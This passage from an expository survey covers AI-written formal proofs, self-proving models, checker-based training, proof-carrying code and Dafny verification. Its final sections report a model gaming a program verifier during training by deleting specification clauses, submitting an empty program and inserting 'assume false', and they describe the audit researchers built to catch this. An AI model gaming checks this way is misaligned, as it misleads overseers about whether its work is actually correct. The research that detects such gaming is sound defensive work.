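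The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one step of the classification. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the problem to an argument John Walter published in 1986. A key claim in it fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, veterans of the classification, to avoid the faulty claim with a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work, and the list of simple groups did not change.

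A smaller project found similar problems. A team at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick built FormaTheoria, an AI system that formalizes proofs from the original literature and refers doubtful points to people. Between January and August 2026 it formalized four theorems that the classification depends on. Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that FormaTheoria found misprints, wrong indices, and two classic texts whose definitions conflicted. One of the four theorems was the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic, the simplest kind, which an earlier team of 15 people took six years to formalize.

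### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the first two cases, mathematicians already had a proof for the agents to translate. In October 2026, models produced both a new result and its formal proof. The result concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals in each clause. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. The hypothesis was that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

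A model at OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a much smaller factor, 2 to the power of a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n).

The fraction after n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. OpenAI published a Lean proof with the result. Anthropic released its own refutation, also formalized in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The model produced 14 million tokens to find the algorithm, a tiny fraction of what the Fermat formalization used.

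The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.66 for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Using the paper's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so the result makes no difference to practical SAT solving.

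A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's proof.

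### What formal proofs cost

Formal proofs are very long. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a third large project, which turned a standard reference work on algebraic geometry into a Lean library in November 2026. Dividing the lines of code by the pages of source text gives a rough idea of the expansion:

| Project | Source pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
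| FormaTheoria's four theorems | 1,037 | 994,000 | about 960 |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 | 16 million | about 2,100 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 | 43.1 million | about 2,900 |

The finished formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. That is about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages, but the comparison is misleading because Wiles could cite centuries of earlier mathematics. Most of what the formal proof needed was not in Mathlib, so Claude had to write it first, including modular curves and the theory of deformation rings.

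Steps that nobody writes out on paper also add length. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a well-known short proof about randomized algorithms. One step requires nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. For k = 3, this holds at n = 10 (1000/1024) but not at n = 9 (729/512), so a Lean proof has to treat short inputs separately. The proof also assumes that a computer can combine a few strings of bits in reasonable time. Fortnow had considered this too obvious to mention, but found it very complicated to formalize, because Lean requires an argument about the individual steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Models are getting past this obstacle too. OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result of this kind before Fortnow's post appeared.

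Checking takes little computation by comparison. Checking the Fermat proof by building it from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores, or about 560 processor hours. Checking the Pythagorean triples proof took 16,000 processor hours. The Fermat build needs 512 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a laptop, but any well-equipped university group could run it.

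Maintenance may be the bigger burden in the long run. In Claude's assessment of its own proof, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. By Claude's account, the proof is also unreadable as mathematics, partly because the release left out the agents' notes. Buzzard was more positive, saying that such machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". That is clearly true within the Fermat proof, where later theorems rest on thousands of earlier ones. For work that other people will use, the Stacks library is probably a better example to follow, because Axiom designed it for others to import and linked each Lean declaration to the matching passage in the original text.

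Individuals can carry out smaller projects. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### What a person still has to read

Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines to trust the Fermat proof, but someone does have to read the statement. In Lean, one way to write it is:

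```
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparison, all of which Lean and Mathlib already define. The agents introduced many definitions of their own while proving it, some narrower than the standard ones. These can't weaken the result, because none appears in the final statement.

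The classification of finite simple groups is harder to read. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated it in Lean long before anyone had formalized the proof. The statement is short, but it refers to every family on the list and to the 26 exceptions, and a reader has to check the definition of each. If someone defined one family too broadly, it might include groups that belong nowhere on the list, and the theorem would be weaker than the one mathematicians proved.

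The reader also has to look at the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Van Doorn's library had an extra axiom that "proves" any proposition, which was a sensible shortcut because he wanted only to state theorems. But with that axiom, Lean would accept 1 = 2. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and the Fermat proof uses only the three standard ones.

A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what was proved, because the kernel doesn't check that the name matches the statement. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains results named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but it proves only the special cases it needs. Its documentation warns against citing any of these results as a formalization of the general theorem.

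Szeider did this kind of reading for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He read the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. He did not judge the proof. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but readers have to rely on the written proof for the paper's stronger bound.

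## How is a model trained to satisfy a fixed checker?

Lean's kernel can reject a model's bad proofs, but the model has to be trained to write better ones. Amit and colleagues studied how to do this training with a *fixed checker*, a program that people write and that training does not change. They call a model *self-proving* if it answers a question and then proves to such a checker that the answer is right. In general, the checker may send the model questions over several rounds, and the record of the exchange is called a *transcript*. The divisor checker sends no questions, so its transcript is just the answer and the two coefficients, such as 18, 4 and −5.

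### Why training can't fool a sound checker

A model's verifiability, the share of questions on which the checker accepts its answer and certificate, depends on which questions people ask. A model trained on numbers up to 10,000 may prove almost none of its answers about larger numbers. Soundness doesn't depend on the questions, so the checker will still reject wrong answers about larger numbers.

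If verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, accuracy is at least β − s. A wrong answer to any question passes with probability at most s, so answers that are both wrong and accepted make up at most s of the total. The remaining accepted answers, at least β − s of the total, are right.

With a sound checker for the right claim, wrong answers can add at most s to the acceptance rate, whereas with a fallible judge, wrong answers that look right could account for the entire rise in the score. This limit is the strongest argument that certificates can keep models from learning to give answers that only look right. If training raises acceptance from 40% to 90%, the share of answers that are both right and proved must have risen by at least 50 percentage points minus s. The bound holds even after months of training against this particular checker. A reward model has no such bound, because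 developers measure its accuracy on ordinary outputs and training then pushes the model being trained toward unusual ones.

The argument fails if the checker accepts some wrong answers, even if it never rejects a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which the correct output is a particular string of 12 digits, each 1 or 2, and a deliberately weak checker that looks only at the last two. A quarter of the 4,096 possible strings pass, so a model can get full reward without learning the first ten digits.

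### Learning from accepted transcripts

Amit and colleagues' first method, *transcript learning*, trains a model to imitate transcripts that the checker has accepted. If a transcript has "252, 198" followed by "18, 4, −5", training adjusts the model to make that continuation more likely, one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) at a time.

This directly raises the probability that the model reproduces the example exactly. That probability is never higher than the model's verifiability, because the checker accepts every example and also accepts other certificates, such as −7 and 9. Training therefore raises a lower bound on verifiability.

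Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, transcript learning yields a model that fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, on average over training runs. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to C²/ε², where C is the maximum number of tokens the model sends to the checker. Doubling the length of the certificates quadruples the number of examples in the bound, so it helps to design short ones. One condition is that the probability of reproducing the examples is a concave function of the model's parameters, so that training can't get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, so the theorem can guide their training but doesn't guarantee the result.

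For many problems, an ordinary program can produce the training examples, as the extended Euclidean algorithm does for greatest common divisors. When no fast program exists, it may be possible to choose the solution first and build the problem from it. Amit and colleagues give the example of the Diffie–Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key, which uses a large prime p and requires the prime factors of p − 1 during setup. Factoring a large number is hard, but a program can easily multiply some primes, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. If it isn't, the program tries again. For instance, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime, so 43 becomes the problem and 2, 3 and 7 become the certificate.

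The drawback is that the model practices only on problems the program generates. If the program only multiplied primes below 1,000, the model would never see a case where p − 1 has a large prime factor. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn patterns in how the program builds problems instead of a general method, and they recommend using varied generators and testing the model on other kinds of input.

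### Learning from the checker's verdict

The second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no example transcripts. The model produces an answer and a certificate, and the training program runs the checker. If the checker accepts, training makes that output more likely. If it rejects, nothing changes. On average, the updates follow

∇ verifiability = E[ Acc × ∇ log P(output) ],

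where Acc is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, P is the probability that the model gives to its own output, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest. This method increases verifiability itself instead of a lower bound, so −7 and 9 earn as much as 4 and −5.

Running a checker takes far less effort than asking a person, and a training program can do it millions of times. But the checker returns only a single bit, accept or reject. If the model answers 18 with 4 and −4, the rejection doesn't show that only the last number is wrong.

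### Writing out the steps

The third method returns to imitation but adds the intermediate steps of the calculation to each example. Amit and colleagues call these *annotations*. For 252 and 198, the extended Euclidean algorithm goes through these steps:

| Remainder | Coefficient of 252 | Times the next remainder fits |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | 1 | 1 |
| 198 | 0 | 3 |
| 54 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | −3 | 2 |

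For example, the row for 36 records that 36 = −3 × 252 + 4 × 198. To get the coefficient of 252 for the next remainder, 18, the algorithm subtracts 1 times the coefficient for 36 from the coefficient for 54, which gives 1 − 1 × (−3) = 4. Each step needs only a little arithmetic, whereas a model without annotations has to produce 4 and −5 directly from 252 and 198.

A simple program removes the annotations before the certificate reaches the checker. The checker stays as small as before, and a mistake in the annotations does no harm if the final coefficients are right.

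### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tried all three methods on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained a tiny one, with 6.3 million parameters, from scratch on greatest common divisors of whole numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The last column of the table below is the difference between the other two, because this checker never accepts a wrong answer.

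| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Correctness hardly varied, but verifiability rose from 60.3% to 96.0%. Knowing an answer and being able to prove it are evidently separate skills, perhaps because an answer can be easier to guess than a certificate. For example, the greatest common divisor of 9,973 and 9,967 is 1, a very common answer that a model could guess. A certificate for it is −1,661 and 1,662, and changing either number by one makes it invalid.

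The number format may also help the model more with answers than with proofs. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. That narrows down the common divisor but helps much less with the coefficients. They found that bases with more prime factors gave higher verifiability, but only by a few percentage points.

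The annotations did not improve correctness because the examples put the answer before the steps. The model therefore writes its answer first, and the steps can help only with the certificate.

Verifier feedback was the slowest method, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Runs with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes each. When good examples are available, imitating them is the better way to start.

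The annotated models learned something beyond carrying out the written steps of the Euclidean algorithm. Amit and colleagues tested this by cutting off the annotations after a fixed number of steps. A model that could only copy the procedure would then fail on every pair that needs more steps, which would limit its accuracy. All of the models exceeded that limit.

The experiment shows that the training works, but the trained model has no practical use, since the Euclidean algorithm already finds these certificates quickly and without errors. The methods also require a separate model for each kind of problem. Amit and colleagues leave to future work the training of a single model that can satisfy many checkers.

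### A network that proves satisfiability

In *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) trained a network called NeuRes on a harder problem. NeuRes takes a formula made of clauses and searches at the same time for an assignment that satisfies it and a proof that none exists. Either one serves as a certificate.

The proofs use a rule called *resolution*, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. From "a or b" and "a or not b" it derives "a", because one of the two clauses requires a whether b is true or false. From "not a or b" and "not a or not b" it derives "not a". Combining "a" with "not a" gives the empty clause, which completes a proof that these four clauses have no solution. At each step NeuRes scores every pair of clauses that can be combined and picks the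 highest-scoring pair, and ordinary code derives the new clause. Every step is therefore valid, though it may be useless, so the network can run out of time but can't give a false proof.

Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 16,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with certificates from a conventional solver. They compared it with NeuroSAT, an earlier network that had learned from millions of formulas labeled only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". They also added a small classifier to NeuRes that predicts the label without giving a certificate. On new formulas with 40 variables, the success rates were:

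| | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRes, with certificate | 96.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| NeuRes, prediction only | 84.3% | 99.2% | 91.7% |
| NeuroSAT, prediction only | 73% | 96% | 85% |

NeuRes, which proves its answers, did better than the classifier that only predicts them, the reverse of the divisor result. This is probably because NeuRes can check its work as it goes. It tries a new assignment after every resolution step and stops when one works, whereas the classifier guesses only once. A checker that takes little compute is therefore useful when the model answers questions as well as when it trains.

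The checker also let NeuRes improve on the solver that supplied its training proofs. Solvers often produce longer proofs than necessary. During training, Ghanem and colleagues had NeuRes attempt each problem and replaced the solver's proof whenever NeuRes found a shorter one. This shortened 90% of the proofs and cut the total number of proof steps by about 32%. The replacements were safe because the checker ensured that each was valid, whereas an unreliable judge could have filled the training set with short, wrong proofs.

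NeuRes is still slower than its teacher, averaging 45 milliseconds per formula against the solver's 4.5, although NeuRes is a Python prototype and the solver is written in C, a much faster language. Letting the network take its three best steps at a time cut its average to 29 milliseconds and raised the success rate to 99.9%. Formulas with 40 variables are also very small compared with the ones that industrial solvers handle.

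### When every attempt fails

NeuRes and the first and third divisor methods all learn from examples. Reinforcement learning without examples can get stuck at the start, because a model that never produces an accepted certificate never gets a reward. This is more likely when a model must give certificates, because they are hard to guess. For example, if a model knows that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18 but picks both coefficients at random between −100 and 100, only 14 of the 40,401 possible pairs are valid, or about one in 2,900.

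Most current methods share the problem. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an *advantage*,

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and, as *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the question. The random guesser above would see this happen in more than 99% of its groups.

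Real training sets contain such questions. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) gave a small language model 64 tries at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and the model never solved 147 of them. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), a model often makes no progress on a hard question for many training steps and then abruptly starts solving it.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested remedies for zero rewards on a path-finding task. The model gets a list of links in a network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to find the path from the center to the end of a particular branch. A small language model never succeeded at first. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant to help with rare rewards. Two of these give credit for individual steps, judging each step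 by whether it makes success more likely when a model continues from there. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step looks equally bad. Using a stronger model for the continuations gave some signal but still did not lead to success.

Adding easier networks to the training set did work, with no change to the algorithm, but only with some kinds of network. The model learned to search from networks with five branches of five nodes. Networks with only two branches didn't help on the hard task, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Networks with two-node branches didn't help either, because it learned to look up a single link.

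For self-proving models, Amit and colleagues recommend transcript learning until the checker accepts a reasonable share of the model's certificates, then verifier feedback. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* similarly uses a teacher's guidance to help the model reach its first successes.

### Certificates and answer keys

Amit and colleagues published their method in May 2024. That November, *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Amit and colleagues describe this as their own method plus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The training loop is much the same in both, but the checker is often different.

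*Tulu 3* used 29,946 training questions, half of them mathematics problems. For these, the program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with a stored one. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) treats this kind of comparison as the standard form of the method. If the stored answer is right, a wrong final answer can't match it, so the model can't earn reward by being persuasive. But somebody has to know the answer beforehand, whereas a certificate checker can reward a model for solving a problem that nobody has solved.

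An answer key also rewards right answers that the model reached by bad reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to produce the correct answer, 1/4. Mang and colleagues trained a small model with answer-key rewards and gave it 1,024 tries at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. It got the right final answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but reached it by valid reasoning on only 26.7%. In some solutions the right answer simply appeared after several failed attempts, and the researchers suspect the model had memorized it.

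Training a model against an answer key also doesn't reliably teach it to show work that others can check. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with rewards for the final answer only. On 17 of the tasks, a second model became less able to work out the answer from the written reasoning alone. On 19, the trained model's answer depended less on its own reasoning than before. Both measures improved reliably on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, probably because the model needed to reason to solve them.

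The other half of the *Tulu 3* questions required outputs that satisfy a stated constraint, such as a particular format. A program can check the output directly, without a stored answer or a separate certificate. But passing proves only that the output meets the constraint, so a badly written essay can pass if it has the right number of paragraphs.

In an optimization problem such as planning a delivery route, a program can easily check that the route visits every customer and add up its length, but this doesn't show that no shorter route exists. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) therefore rewards a model by comparing its solutions with one another, which doesn't require knowing the best one.

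Code tests are weaker still. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that failing a test is evidence that a program is wrong, but passing shows only that the tests found no fault. Some researchers instead reward a model when a program verifier accepts a proof about its code, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) does with the Dafny language. The verifier is then checking a certificate, and the proof covers every input that the specification allows instead of a handful of test cases.

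## Can a program come with a proof that it is safe and correct?

A certificate for a greatest common divisor covers a single answer, but a proof about a program has to cover the answers it gives on every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Users then only need to check the proof once, before the first run.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, looked for a safe way to run code from an unknown supplier inside an operating system. Their main example was the packet filter, a small program that examines each arriving network packet and decides whether to pass it to an application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel (its core, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), but a faulty or malicious program there could overwrite anything in memory.

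Operating systems could already limit this danger by running the filter through an interpreter that checks every memory access, but this was slow. They could also accept only code with a trusted digital signature, but a signature shows where code came from, and a supplier can sign an unsafe program.

With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier sends a proof of safety along with the machine code:

1. The host, which is the system that will run the code, publishes a safety policy. Packet filters could read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, so that they always finish. The policy also lists what the code can rely on, such as every packet having at least 64 bytes.
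2. The supplier writes the filter, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof.
3. The host works through the machine code and derives the exact statement that must be true for the code to be safe.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this statement. If it does, the host runs the code with no further checks.

The host has to derive the statement itself. Otherwise, a supplier could send dangerous code with a valid proof about some harmless program.

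To derive the statement, the host goes backwards through the instructions. Each read adds the condition that the address is readable, each write adds the condition that the address is writable, and each branch splits the condition into two cases. In a small example from the same paper, the host keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the code tests the tag and, if it is not zero, adds 1 to the data word. The host then derives this condition:

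the tag and the data word are readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable.

This follows from the policy in a few steps, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. If the supplier had left out the test, the condition would be that the data word is always writable. The policy doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof would exist.

An attacker can't get the host to accept unsafe code by altering the code on its way there. The change usually alters the condition derived from the code, so the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too.

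Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters for common network protocols (IP, ARP and TCP):

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

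The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the checker was about five pages of C. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a widely used interpreter. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the researchers' network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as checking it had taken.

### Safe but not necessarily correct

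The policy put no condition on which packets a filter accepted, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. That choice doesn't affect the host's security. One policy could therefore cover all four filters, whereas proofs of correctness would have needed a separate specification for each.

Memory safety was also easier to prove automatically. The four filters have no loops, and a simple theorem prover found their proofs in 5 to 10 seconds once the researchers had given it some facts about arithmetic. The researchers also tried a checksum routine with a loop. The host could check its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the *loop invariant* by hand, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Necula and Lee considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

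Linux later took a different approach with eBPF, the successor to BPF, which lets users load programs into the kernel without a proof. Instead, the kernel contains an analyzer that tries to show that each program is safe. The analyzer relies on rough estimates, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up n bytes, and the second starts at byte n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it always fits. But the analyzer tracks only that the second record's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the record could end at byte 1600 and rejects the program.

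Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers, brings back proof-carrying code for such cases. When the analyzer cannot finish its analysis, the kernel outputs the statement that needs proving, a solver outside the kernel proves it, and the kernel checks the proof. For the buffer program, the proof is 33 steps and 852 bytes long, and its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800. With this method, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The kernel only has to contain a checker of about 5,000 lines of code, while such solvers have more than 500,000. Cai and colleagues, who found 13 bugs in that checker, have since built a replacement and proved it correct.

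These proofs still establish only that a program can't harm the kernel. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, lets programmers annotate their C code with other properties they want to prove. A compiler carries the annotations over into the eBPF program, where a small checker can use them.

### How a program verifier works

To prove that a program is correct, someone first has to write down what it should do. Program verifiers are tools for writing these specifications and checking code against them. The verifier Dafny has its own programming language, while Verus works with Rust and Nagini with Python.

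Here is a linear search in Dafny. It looks through an array from the beginning and returns the position of the first item equal to the target, or the length of the array if there is none:

```
method Search(s: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= s.Length
  ensures pos < s.Length ==> s[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> s[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < s.Length && s[pos] != target
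    invariant 0 <= pos <= s.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> s[j] != target
    decreases s.Length - pos
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that start with "ensures" are *postconditions*, which must be true when the method finishes. They require that the result is between 0 and the length, that any result below the length is a position of the target, and that no earlier item is the target. If positions are counted from 0, the only result that satisfies all three for the array 7, 3, 5, 3 and the target 3 is 1. For the target 8, it is 4.

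A *precondition*, which Dafny marks with "requires", limits the inputs that the method must handle. This method has none, but a binary search would require the array to be sorted.

The invariants and the "decreases" line are *proof annotations*. They don't affect what the program does when it runs, but they help the verifier prove the *proof obligations*, the separate facts that together make the program correct:

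1. The invariants are true at the start, when pos is 0 and there are no earlier items.
2. Each pass keeps them true. The loop continues only if pos is below the length and the item there is not the target. After pos goes up by 1, it is still at most the length, and no item before it is the target.
3. Every array access is within bounds, since the program looks at s[pos] only after testing that pos is below the length.
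4. The postconditions are true at the end. The loop stops when pos reaches the length or when the item at pos is the target, and the invariants rule out an earlier match.
5. The loop finishes, because s.Length − pos falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.

The verifier examines a single, arbitrary pass through the loop, but the argument covers arrays of any length. The verifier can use only what the invariants state about earlier passes, so if the programmer left out the invariant about earlier items, Dafny would reject the method even though the code is correct.

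A false invariant can't get a wrong program accepted either, because the verifier has to prove the invariants too. But unlike the proofs in proof-carrying code, annotations leave out most of the reasoning. The verifier fills it in with an SMT solver, which is similar to a SAT solver but also handles numbers and arrays. The solver is therefore part of the trusted base, and it may run out of time on a correct program.

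Writing annotations takes experts a long time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, so people have mostly verified critical software such as operating system kernels and cryptography. Language models could make verification practical for much more software if they learned to write the proofs.

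### Rewarding partial proofs

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models for this with Dafny and Nagini. In *annotation repair*, the model has to restore the annotations removed from a correct program. In *code generation*, it gets only the specification and has to write both the code and the annotations. It has up to 20 turns to run the program, read the verifier's error messages, and submit several versions, of which the best counts.

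Most early attempts fail, so a pass-or-fail reward gives the model little to learn from. But the verifier also reports which obligations it could not prove. The researchers sort these into five categories (postconditions, preconditions, safety, invariants and termination) and compute the *obligation ratio*,

Ω = sum of (weight × share proved) / sum of weights,

over the categories that occur in the problem. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a problem has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and the model's program fails one postcondition. The ratio is then (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78.

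The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts. If the model's own annotations counted toward that number, it could add the invariant "true", which every loop maintains, and get credit for proving it.

In one annotation repair problem, the program had to decide whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model first proposed the invariant that the program's counter never exceeds 1, which is false if the value occurs twice, and scored 0.33. It then replaced this invariant with one linking the counter to the result and scored 0.67. The program verified on the fourth attempt. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three attempts the same score.

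Annotation repair adds *hidden probes*, which test whether the model's annotations establish the same intermediate facts as a known proof. In the linear search, one such fact is that no item before pos is the target. The training program inserts each fact into the model's solution at the same place as in the known proof, and the verifier tries to prove it from the model's annotations. The model never sees the probes. They have to be separate assertions rather than extra loop invariants, because the verifier assumes invariants at the start of each pass and would use each probe to help prove itself. The training program also drops any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this removed about two thirds of the candidate probes and left most problems with none, so the probes mainly help with the harder problems.

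### Changing the question

A verifier checks a program against the specification it is given, so a model can also pass by changing that specification. In the linear search, the model could delete the last postcondition and always return the length of the array. Both remaining postconditions would be true, and Dafny would accept a search that never finds anything. The model could also add a precondition that the array is empty, so that the proof would only have to cover that case.

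Another trick is to leave the specification unchanged and assume what is hard to prove. Dafny accepts the line "assume false", which tells the verifier to treat a false statement as true, so every proof obligation after that line passes.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore run an *integrity audit* on every submission, and its result overrides the verifier's. One part extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original clause by clause, ignoring changes in layout but flagging any clause that is weakened, added or missing. The other part searches for assumptions, axioms and commands that exclude code from verification, unless they were already in the problem.

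The score is the obligation ratio, plus 2 for a complete and honest proof, minus 1 for failing the audit, and minus a further 3 if the submission assumes something it should prove. This gives the following order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
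| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption, even if the program verifies | −2 or lower |

The model therefore does better by submitting an honest failure than by cheating. Without the penalty for not submitting, the model might learn to give up, because most early attempts score near zero.

The audit caught both kinds of cheating. In one episode, the model submitted an almost empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit found the specification missing, and the score was −0.6. In another, the problem required a method that, given x and y more than 2 apart, returns a whole number whose square lies between them. This is impossible for some inputs, such as 4 and 8. The model worked this out, wrote "assume false", and passed the verifier. The audit reduced its score to −3.

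Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. After training, the largest model's failure rate fell to almost zero. Comparing specifications is more reliable than searching for assumptions, because the original specification is known. The search relies on a list of known tricks, so it can miss any that aren't listed.

### What the training achieved

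The largest model had 35 billion parameters. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench problems on which its final program passed both the verifier and the audit:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating known solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Grading the reward made little difference to annotation repair, where the gap of 1.5 points is two problems out of 129. In code generation it added more than 22 points, probably because a pass-or-fail scheme gives no reward until the model gets both the code and the proof right.

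Imitation made the model worse at both tasks. It was the best method in the divisor experiment, but the examples there showed every step of the calculation. The DafnyBench solutions show only the finished proof, so they don't teach a model how to respond to an error message.

Part of the gain came from a second model, a *proof specialist*. The researchers trained a copy of the model to repair annotations, then had it rewrite the annotations of each program the main model submitted. They counted the higher of the scores before and after the rewrite. Without the specialist, the success rate on code generation was 88.7%, still well above the pass-or-fail result. The specialist rarely changed the code, so it helped mainly by finishing proofs of programs that were already correct.

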